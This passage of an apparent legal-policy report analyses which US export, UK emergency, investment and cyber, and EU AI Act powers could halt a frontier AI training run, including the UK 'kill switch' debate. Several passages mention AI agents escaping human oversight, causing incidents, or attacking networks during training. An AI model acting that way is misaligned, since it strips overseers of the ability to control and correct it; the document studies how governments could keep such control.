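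In 2021, though, BIS also cited the entry on foreign military intelligence services, so it was using the clause to help carry out a power that Congress had already granted. BIS's later conduct suggests that only Congress can extend the list. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to extend section 744.6 to more military and intelligence users and cited the December 2022 amendment as authority. Section 744.6 still did not include that extension in August 2026. After the tariff ruling, a court would be unlikely to read a clause about "any other action" as authorizing a licensing system for American AI research.

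Congress could create the power by adding "the training of artificial intelligence models above a size set by the Secretary" to section 4812. The existing notice procedure could then apply to the Texas run with little change to the regulations. Congress would also need to amend the policy statement, because otherwise the company could argue that preventing accidents at home is not one of ECRA's purposes.

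### Restricting chips that are already installed

BIS has recently claimed authority over chips long after their delivery. Its remote access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they may not import. New section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing speed, to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 15,824 points each, reach that total.

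The rule can also apply to chips lawfully installed years earlier. If a foreign data centre starts giving such customers that much computing power, its operator needs BIS's permission, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) advises companies to check whether their existing operations need authorisation within 90 days.

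BIS can regulate a new use of a chip already installed abroad because changing an item's end-use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, a category that does not cover the same change within the United States. BIS (2026) described the rule as a response to computing arrangements in third countries, and the rule's limits on customers would not affect an American company training for itself.

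The rule may exceed BIS's authority even as applied abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule appears to expand the agency's authority by regulating a service as well as an export. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. A company challenging the rule would ask why BIS wanted a new statute if it already had the power. An attempt to extend the theory to American data centres would face the same objection, and the word "foreign" in the definition would be a further obstacle.

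The government has a more literal argument for taking the Texas chips. 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(10) lets Commerce "inspect, search, detain, or seize" items subject to controls under the Act. The clause also mentions illegal exports, but grammatically that condition applies only to "conveyances", such as trucks and ships. The Texas chips are on the control list, so BIS could claim the power to seize them even though nobody plans to export them.

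A court would almost certainly reject this. Congress placed the seizure power among the tools for "carrying out" an export statute, between a duty to identify controlled items and a power to monitor shipments. Read without that context, the power would also let agents seize controlled equipment from any American data centre or university laboratory without alleging any wrongdoing.

Licences give BIS more practical influence. Section 4813(a)(5) lets Commerce attach conditions to them and suspend or revoke them. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. If an American developer needed a licence for a new data centre there, BIS could ask it to pause a training run at home in return. A court might find that condition too remote from the export, but the developer might accept it to avoid losing a year in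 litigation. The example company trains only in Texas, so on the facts given it has no export licence for BIS to withhold.

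## Deemed exports and foreign staff at AI laboratories, from the 1990s to 2026

The deemed-export rule could apply to the Texas company even though it ships nothing abroad, because a third of its researchers are foreign nationals. The rule is about thirty years old, and Congress wrote it into ECRA in 2018. If BIS controlled the company's weights or training code, those researchers would need licences to keep working on them.

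### Who counts as foreign, and what counts as a release

The part of the EAR that contains the deemed export rule dates from March 1996, according to *§ 734.15*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulations. Until 2016, the rule treated releasing technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to the person's "home country or countries" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). The current text, BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers any release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, but expressly excludes object code.

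The rule does not count American citizens, permanent residents or the "protected individuals" of immigration law, chiefly refugees and people with asylum, as foreign persons. The older text in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also exempts protected individuals. Everyone else is foreign, including an engineer who has worked in Texas for ten years on a temporary visa. The 2016 text assigns each foreign person to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The earlier phrase "or countries" had left room to count China too.

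A release requires actual disclosure. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. A foreign engineer whose account could open a folder has therefore received nothing until he opens it. But giving him a password or decryption key in order to cause a release requires the same authorisation as the release itself.

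The exclusion of object code rests on a similar idea. Programmers write source code, which people can read, but computers execute object code, which people mostly cannot read. Someone with only the object code can run a program without learning how its makers built it. Reverse engineering can recover some of that knowledge, but it is slow, and BIS accepted the risk.

Weights do not fit neatly on either side of this line. Like object code, they are numbers that a computer uses and nobody can read. But a person who holds them has the most valuable thing the company makes, and the Harvard essay concludes that access to them is probably a release of technology. Rozenshtein also considers weights the cleanest fit for export control. BIS's control list entry of January 2025 classed them as technology, which avoided the object-code exclusion. A company could still argue that looking at billions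 of numbers reveals nothing to a person, but that would not help if a researcher copied the file, because the rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology. Whether sending prompts to a model releases anything is a separate dispute.

### Published work and closed laboratories

The EAR do not cover published technology, meaning technology the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. They also exclude fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that plans to post its training code online qualifies easily.

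A closed laboratory does not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion, because it keeps its weights and training methods secret in order to sell access to the model. A single technique could qualify if the company intended to publish a paper on it, but the training run that produced the technique would not.

Under the publication exclusion, a company that may not send its weights to its own French engineer could apparently post them on the internet for everyone, after which the EAR would no longer apply to them. The 2025 control on weights had the same gap because it covered only unpublished weights. Officials worried about a dangerous model would want to close the gap before barring any staff, because a developer could otherwise get its engineers back by publishing the weights.

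### Why BIS exempted foreign engineers in 2022

The rule requires a licence only if BIS controls the technology for the person's country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its control on model weights, and has since removed it. Training code for general-purpose models appears to have no control list entry of its own. The foreign researchers in Texas can therefore work without licences unless BIS adds an entry or sends the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. Commerce used such a letter in June 2026 to bar even Anthropic's own foreign employees from two models.

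In October 2022, BIS restricted the technology behind advanced chips and the machines that make them. After deliberating with the National Security Council and getting clearance from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, it left deemed exports out of the new requirements. Companies may therefore show that technology to Chinese nationals in the United States without the licence that the 2022 rules require for sending it to China. BIS officials defended the exemption on security grounds, saying that the benefit to the country of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some employees would pass secrets to China.

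The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal auditor, argued for more caution in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). China's government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and its military, and it acquires technology through espionage as well as investment and trade. BIS relies partly on companies' own controls, such as vetting and limits on access, but had no programme to test whether those controls work. OIG wanted BIS to write a plan to reduce the risk, though it did not dispute the exemption itself. BIS at first declined, but in August 2024 it agreed with the recommendation and said it was planning more outreach to companies.

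When BIS asked for public comment on the exemption, most respondents supported it, warning that licensing would hamper recruitment, force out experienced employees and disrupt project planning. Most of these complaints came from interested parties, but the departments responsible for security had accepted much the same reasoning a year earlier. The auditors' criticism applies at least as strongly to weights, because a thief needs an advanced factory to use a stolen chip design but only a sufficiently large cluster to use stolen weights.

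### Getting a licence

A licensing officer checks that the application is complete, then confirms the identity of everyone named in it and the classification of the technology. The officer also considers the stated use and whether the recipient may have the technology. Enforcement staff may make a recommendation, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the case, and a senior officer signs off. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee. The committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal year 2023, and 45 of them went up to officials at assistant secretary level, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

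BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025 and took an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average in fiscal year 2023 was 38 days. Applications concerning China take longer. In 2022 they took about 90 days, compared with 43 for others, according to Senate testimony reported by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The 2025 report does not count deemed exports separately. BIS has a statistical series for them, but the latest edition on its licensing page covers 2018 to 2022. According to an older report, BIS approved 777 licences for China in fiscal year 2002, and 40% of them, or about 310, were for deemed exports.

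In fiscal year 2023 BIS approved 85% of all applications, denied 2% and returned 13% without a decision. Leaving out the returned applications raises the approval rate to 98%, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, has examined the effect of this choice on the figures for China. Applications for China are approved less often. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023) quotes the Commerce official then in charge of licensing, who said that BIS and its partner agencies had denied or returned about 26% of those applications, including those for deemed exports.

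Companies complain mostly about delay. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies for the US-China Business Council, whose members do business in China and want looser controls. About a third reported delays in deemed-export licences, and some described rejections they thought unjustified, trouble recruiting foreigners and research projects they could not staff. Only about 20 companies seem to have answered the question about delays, so a third is about seven companies, and few of the respondents are likely to train frontier models.

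BIS could probably handle the extra paperwork from AI developers. A thousand new applications would add about 3% to the 2025 total, and GAO found that the bureau's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Judging the applications would be harder, because officials would have to decide what each researcher could learn from a particular part of a training system.

### How many researchers the rule would cover

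The large AI developers do not publish the citizenship of their research staff, so the best available figures are indirect. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the education of researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures include university researchers and record where people studied, not their citizenship. Many of the foreign graduates have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who would need a licence is well below the 63% who studied outside the United States. The one-third assumed for the Texas company is plausible but not measured.

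The effect on those researchers would depend on what BIS controls. A control on weights alone might change the work of only a few people, since developers already have reason to keep weights away from most of their staff to prevent theft. But researchers read and edit training code every day, and reading it is plainly the kind of inspection that reveals source code, so a control on code would shut most of the foreign staff out of their ordinary work.

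### The Texas run without a third of its researchers

Suppose an AI company has 300 researchers, 100 of whom are foreigners without green cards or asylum. On the first day of a training run, BIS sends the company a letter requiring a licence to release the weights, the training code or the unpublished methods behind them to any foreign person. Without one, the 100 can no longer open the code, copy a checkpoint or sit in meetings where colleagues discuss those methods. The chips keep computing, and the other 200 researchers can still restart failed machines and change settings.

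The company would lose time mainly when something broke and nobody left could find the cause. If faults normally take up 5% of the time, a run that needs 116 days of computing takes about 122 days. If losing the foreign staff doubled the share of time lost to faults, the run would take about 129 days, so the order would delay it by about a week. The damage would be greater during reinforcement learning, when researchers keep redesigning the tasks, or if one of the 100 were the only person who understood an essential component.

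If the company applied for licences on the first day and waited 62 days, the 2025 average, its researchers would return with about half of the computation left. If the licences took 90 days, as China cases did in 2022, Chinese researchers would return for about the last five weeks. BIS could also refuse the licences or grant them with conditions.

The company would probably reorganise instead of waiting. Citizens and permanent residents would run the training, while the foreign researchers worked on products, data or papers intended for publication. Because potential access is not a release, the company would not need separate buildings, only locked code repositories, good records of who opened what, and care in informal conversations between the two groups.

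The company would also have to work out correctly which of its staff the export rules restrict. Immigration law forbids employers to discriminate against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless another law requires it. Other civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin, so the company could not bar everyone born in China when some of them are now Americans. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export compliance checks had put unlawful demands on permanent residents. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by citing export rules that in fact treat them like citizens, but dropped the case in 2025.

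Moving the foreign researchers to a London office would not avoid the need for a licence to work on the same code, because sending it there would be an ordinary export and would need one too. They could start new work abroad or take their skills to a foreign competitor. Until 2016, the definition of release included applying abroad technical experience gained in the United States, but the current definition does not. Rozenshtein argues that barring foreign staff would make it very difficult for American developers to attract the people their lead depends on.

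He also points out that the order could shut out researchers the company needs to fix the problem that alarmed the government. In the Texas case, some of the 100 might be testing checkpoints for dangerous abilities. The run would then continue with fewer people watching for those abilities, which is a strong reason not to substitute staff restrictions for a halt order.

Deemed-export rules would be a poor substitute even if officials accepted that drawback. If BIS refuses a licence, the company may not show its technology to the person named, but the other 200 researchers can carry on. BIS cannot treat those 200 as foreign, because ECRA defines who is a foreign person. A company staffed almost entirely by foreign persons might have to pause while it recruited Americans, but the Texas company could comply fully and still finish its training run.

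## What British law could stop, 2002 to 2026

Suppose the example company sets up in England instead of Texas, with the other facts unchanged and the state fund foreign to Britain too. The foreign researchers are no longer a legal problem, because Britain has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. British ministers, like the President, need legal authority to interfere with private property, and Parliament has never passed an Act about AI training. Ministers would have to find the power in laws on exports, emergencies and company takeovers, or in a cyber security bill that Parliament had not yet passed at the start of December 2026.

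### Export controls

The Export Control Act 2002 replaced powers that Parliament had granted at the outbreak of war in 1939 and that governments had used ever since. It followed a judge's inquiry into British companies' sales of arms-making machinery to Iraq. The Act lets a Secretary of State control exports of goods, transfers of technology, technical assistance, and trade in goods between foreign countries. The Export Control Order 2008 lists the controlled items and makes it an offence to send them abroad without a licence.

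The Act allows controls on technology transfers within the United Kingdom only where there is reason to believe the technology may be used abroad. The 2008 Order applies these controls only to technology meant for weapons of mass destruction. A person needs a licence to transfer software or technology to someone else in the country if officials have told him, or he knows or suspects, that it is meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them, and he has reason to think the use may take place abroad. The recipient's nationality does not matter.

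Officials who suspected one of the English company's customers could use this rule to stop the company from giving that customer its model, but not to stop the training run, because training a model transfers nothing to anyone. Ministers could add model weights to the list of controlled items, but that would only restrict where the finished model went. They could not control training itself, because the Act only permits controls on moving something, helping someone or arranging a trade. The Act also protects communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless restricting it is necessary.

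### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers, for much shorter periods. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. A threat to human welfare counts only if it may cause one of the following:

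- loss of life
- illness or injury
- homelessness
- damage to property
- disruption of supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications, transport or health services

The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious damage. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, the regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with the problem.

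The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including banning specified activities and confiscating property with or without compensation. They cannot impose military service, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and they must be proportionate to the emergency. The longest prison sentence they can create is three months. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse 30 days after ministers make them, though ministers can then make new ones.

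If tests 30 days into the English run showed that the model could break into the electricity grid's control systems, ministers could call this a situation that threatens to disrupt the supply of energy. They could then make regulations that ban training the model and let police remove the checkpoint. The condition about existing law would help them, because no other statute clearly covers the case.

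A court could quash emergency regulations, because they are secondary legislation. The company would argue that no emergency is about to happen while the model stays in one building, and that ministers could cut the building's network connections instead. The government would point to the Hugging Face break-in, which came before any release. A judge would give that argument some weight if ministers had an alarming test result. If their only evidence were the size of the training run, they would probably lose, because size alone does not show that an emergency is about to happen.

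To hold up the company for the 116 days its run should have taken, the government would need four successive sets of regulations, each put to a vote in both Houses. No government used Part 2 in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act.

A new Act may be the more realistic route. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, because the government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner would let the company's blast furnaces go out. The Act let ministers order steelmakers to keep their furnaces running, but Parliament could forbid a training run just as quickly. British courts cannot strike down an Act. They can declare it incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it.

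### Acquisitions of companies and chips

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister in the Cabinet Office "call in" an acquisition that may endanger national security, examine it, and make a final order with whatever terms are necessary and proportionate to deal with the risk. The order can forbid the deal, reverse it or impose conditions on it. Breaking the order can bring up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

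The Act covers acquisitions of assets, including land, equipment and ideas, as well as companies. The first deal that ministers blocked, in July 2022, was the University of Manchester's agreement to license its designs for a vision sensor to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The government said the technology might help build military capabilities. The final order did not stop the university's own researchers from developing the sensor further.

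The foreign fund's 5% stake in the English company gives ministers little power to intervene under the Act. The main thresholds begin above 25%, although a smaller shareholder counts if it can materially influence the company's policy. Ministers could order a fund with that influence to sell its stake, but the training run would continue.

The Act might reach the company's chips. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and a buyer gains control of an asset when it acquires a right that lets it use the asset. On that wording, the company's purchase of 100,000 chips was an acquisition, and ministers could say that it created a risk to national security by letting the company train a dangerous model. A final order might then forbid the company to use the chips for that purpose.

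The company would object that Parliament wrote the Act to screen who gains control of sensitive things, and that the danger here comes from what the company does with them. The government also says in its policy statement that it expects to call in purchases of assets much less often than purchases of companies. But judges have given ministers considerable latitude under the Act. In 2024 the High Court upheld an order requiring LetterOne, an investment company whose founders included sanctioned Russians, to sell a small broadband company in the east of England. A court might still refuse to read an investment law as a licensing system for computing, but the Act offers the best argument for a lasting halt of any existing British statute.

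The Act's time limits would weaken it. Ministers must call in an acquisition within six months of learning of it, so they might be too late if they had known about the data centre for a year. A full assessment can take 75 working days, or 15 weeks. If ministers called in the purchase on the first day of training and the assessment took that long, only 11 days of the run would remain. To stop training sooner, they would need an interim order, which the Act allows where the parties might do something that would undermine a final order, arguably including completing the model.

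### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require providers of essential services such as water and energy to protect their computer systems. A minister told the committee examining the Bill that it would extend those rules to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and companies that control large electrical loads (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*).

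*The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the Bill makes data centres "essential services". The definition includes the building that houses the computers and its electricity supply, cooling and security. As introduced, the Bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts where the operator used the site only for its own computing. If the English company's 100,000 chips draw 700 watts each, they need 70 megawatts before cooling, so its data centre would far exceed both thresholds.

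The Bill would also let a Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems endangers national security. When the government introduced the Bill, it gave closer monitoring and isolating high-risk systems as examples. In committee, the opposition asked whether Parliament would be able to examine directions that the government had partly blacked out for security reasons, and the minister said it would (Hansard, 2026).

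In August 2026 the government proposed going further by letting ministers order providers to stop using technology from suppliers they consider a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). Under such a rule, an energy company might have to stop using the English developer's model, but the developer could keep training it.

A direction to the data centre itself would come closer to stopping training. If the model attacked the operator's network during training, ministers could tell the operator to isolate the cluster, but training could continue inside it. Unless isolation had failed, an order to switch off the cluster would be harder to justify, because the power is designed to protect regulated systems from attack. If the only worry was what the model might do after release, no system would be under threat yet.

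### The proposed "kill switch"

Some MPs and peers wanted the Bill to include an express power to shut down AI. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let the Secretary of State turn off data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, as did Control AI, which campaigns for strict regulation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have given operators as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. After a shutdown, an operator could have resumed only once it had taken steps to reduce the risk.

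This amendment would have covered training. Its supporters listed the development of a "super-intelligent" AI that could escape human oversight among the dangers. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said the amendment would help if the government believed that someone was developing such a system on British soil. Ministers could have used it to stop the English run, but the notice period would have given the company time to copy its checkpoint to another country. The published description of the plan does not address this gap.

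The Commons finished its first round of work on the Bill on 16 June without adding the power. The proposals MPs rejected that day included one for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, which lost by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

In early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords to let ministers shut down a malfunctioning system as a last resort. According to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, he told peers that the security services and regulators had no specific and fast legal way to force a shutdown. Ministers could cite the Civil Contingencies Act in reply, but the power it gives them has never been used and lapses after a month.

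The government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The statement made safety the companies' responsibility. Officials added that the government was considering further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

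Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to become extremely dangerous, agrees with the government that a national switch has limits. He said turning off access in Britain would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, supported a shutdown power. He also told ITPro, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that Britain needed to rely less on foreign technology companies, a change that would bring Civo customers.

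The government's reply holds where the model runs in an American data centre and British users reach it over the internet. It is much weaker for a run in England, which a shutdown would stop. A shutdown power would also apply if rogue agents were using British computers to attack others. A better argument against a power to stop training is that it would have almost nothing to stop at present. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company that can train its models in other countries, where an order to British data centres would have no effect. To stop those runs, ministers would need a power over the developer's staff and managers in Britain, and the amendments dealt mainly with machines.

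### The AI clause in the Bill

After rejecting a shutdown power, the government moved towards regulating AI developers through the same Bill. On 12 October it said it would consider strengthening the Bill against AI risks and look at how to identify near misses involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A few days later it tabled a new clause.

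Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that the clause gave ministers too much discretion. It would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require the companies to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could fall under the clause if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the developer would then count as a critical supplier. Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine such a large change, and that further regulation might delay British access to American models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

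Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard sells security software for AI agents, thought the clause too weak. When the Bill returned to the Commons, Miller's *Cyber security* described it as letting the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. An MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. The two critics give quite different accounts of how intrusive the clause is, but neither describes a power to stop a company from training. For the English run, the clause could at most add a duty to explain and test the model.

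The clause matters more for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The institute has no statutory powers and depends on developers agreeing to give it access. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to give it legal powers, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. On 1 December the institute's work with developers was still voluntary, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was offering companies its expertise and asking them to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If Parliament passes a clause as strong as the one Smith describes, ministers could require a test that a company had refused, but they would need another law to act on a bad result.

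### The missing frontier AI bill

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it set out its programme in the King's Speech that July and said it would look for suitable legislation. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

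*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Britain has so far left AI to the existing regulators of each sector, such as health and finance. The government has defended a slow, scientific approach by arguing that the risks are still emerging. The committee's supporters can reply that no sector regulator is responsible for an unreleased model, since a health regulator, for example, has no reason to look at one until somebody proposes to use it in a hospital.

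Sobel planned a separate AI Security Bill that would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI", TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported in September. A bill from a backbench MP seldom becomes law without the government's support. Sobel's bill would also have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a company to know whether a training run would be illegal before starting it.

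Burnham spoke more urgently on 30 November, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had probably enabled. He told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could build itself without human control. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, the AI Security Institute had written to him that, on current trends, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain" about the pace. His government still announced no frontier AI bill. It promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, set up a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20 summit in November 2027.

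Burnham wants that agreement to include the principle that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, thinks Britain could act sooner and alone. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, he suggested that ministers make transparency about training data a condition of operating in the country. Parliament would have to legislate for that too, and a developer that refused the condition could withdraw its products from Britain and keep training abroad.

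## What the European Union could stop, 2021 to 2026

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a general law on AI, the AI Act, under which officials can have a frontier model taken off the market. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its duties begin when a company offers an AI model or system to customers or starts using it, usually after the training run that a halt order would target.

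### When the AI Act starts to apply

The Act works like the EU's safety rules for toys and machinery. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with the software that lets people use them. A company takes on duties for a system by placing it on the market or putting it into service. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market, which means first making the model available in the Union in the course of business, free or for payment. The company need not hand over the weights, since the Commission also counts access through an online programming interface, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

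Two exclusions in the Act protect work done before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", according to the copy kept by ETO, a Georgetown University project that collects AI laws. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market" or put into service. A commercial developer would rely on Article 2(8), because research is not its sole purpose. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, confirms that Article 2(8) covers work aimed at a product.

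EU legislators kept to this boundary even when they added a ban to the Act in July 2026. From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to its recitals, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A company breaks the rule by selling or using such a system, though other criminal law may cover the data it trains on.

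Suppose the example company is French and its data centre is in France, with the other facts unchanged. Under the plain wording of Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to its training run until the company releases the model or puts it to use.

### Duties that begin during training

The rules for the largest models make that answer less certain. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, although the developer may try to rebut this. At 10^20 operations a second, the French run would pass that threshold in about 28 hours. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

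The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the duty as arising when a developer expects a model still in training to cross the threshold. A company planning a run of 10^27 operations already knows that it will cross the threshold, so the deadline could pass before training starts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, extend the duties further back. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a model's lifecycle begins with the first large pre-training run, the long opening stage of training, and that developers must assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), anything the same developer later does to the model, before or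 after release, is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. The guidelines therefore cover reinforcement learning too.

The guidelines are non-binding, as Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* points out, and they are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). If the Act does not cover development before release, a duty to assess risk can hardly start with pre-training. Perhaps the duty applies only on release, when a company must show that it managed the risks throughout training. A company that never released its model would then have broken no rule. Recital 97 supports this view, since it ties developers' duties to the moment a model reaches the market. Alternatively, the duty might bind a developer from the start if it means to sell the model. That would fit the notification rule, which would make little sense if developers owed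 nothing until release.

Either way, the company decides whether the risk is low enough to continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that signatories promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its sale or use, if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A signatory whose tests went badly 30 days into a run would have to reduce the danger or stop. But signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the 2026 amendments describe codes of this kind as having limited legal effect.

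### What the Commission can order

Developers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office now has four main powers over general-purpose models:

- to request documents and information (Article 91)
- to evaluate a model itself, if the information is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk (Article 92)
- to request that a developer comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93)
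- to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

Article 93 uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores a request can be fined, as Perez notes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention unreleased models, so that claim depends on the reading that a developer's duties apply during training.

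The AI Office first used its investigatory powers in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One set went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because his firm represents model developers before the Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

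A company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. But requests about models fall under Article 91, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with one. The recipients therefore had good reason to treat the August requests as binding, whatever the Office called them.

On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own results. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers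 and might depend on their tips, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom.

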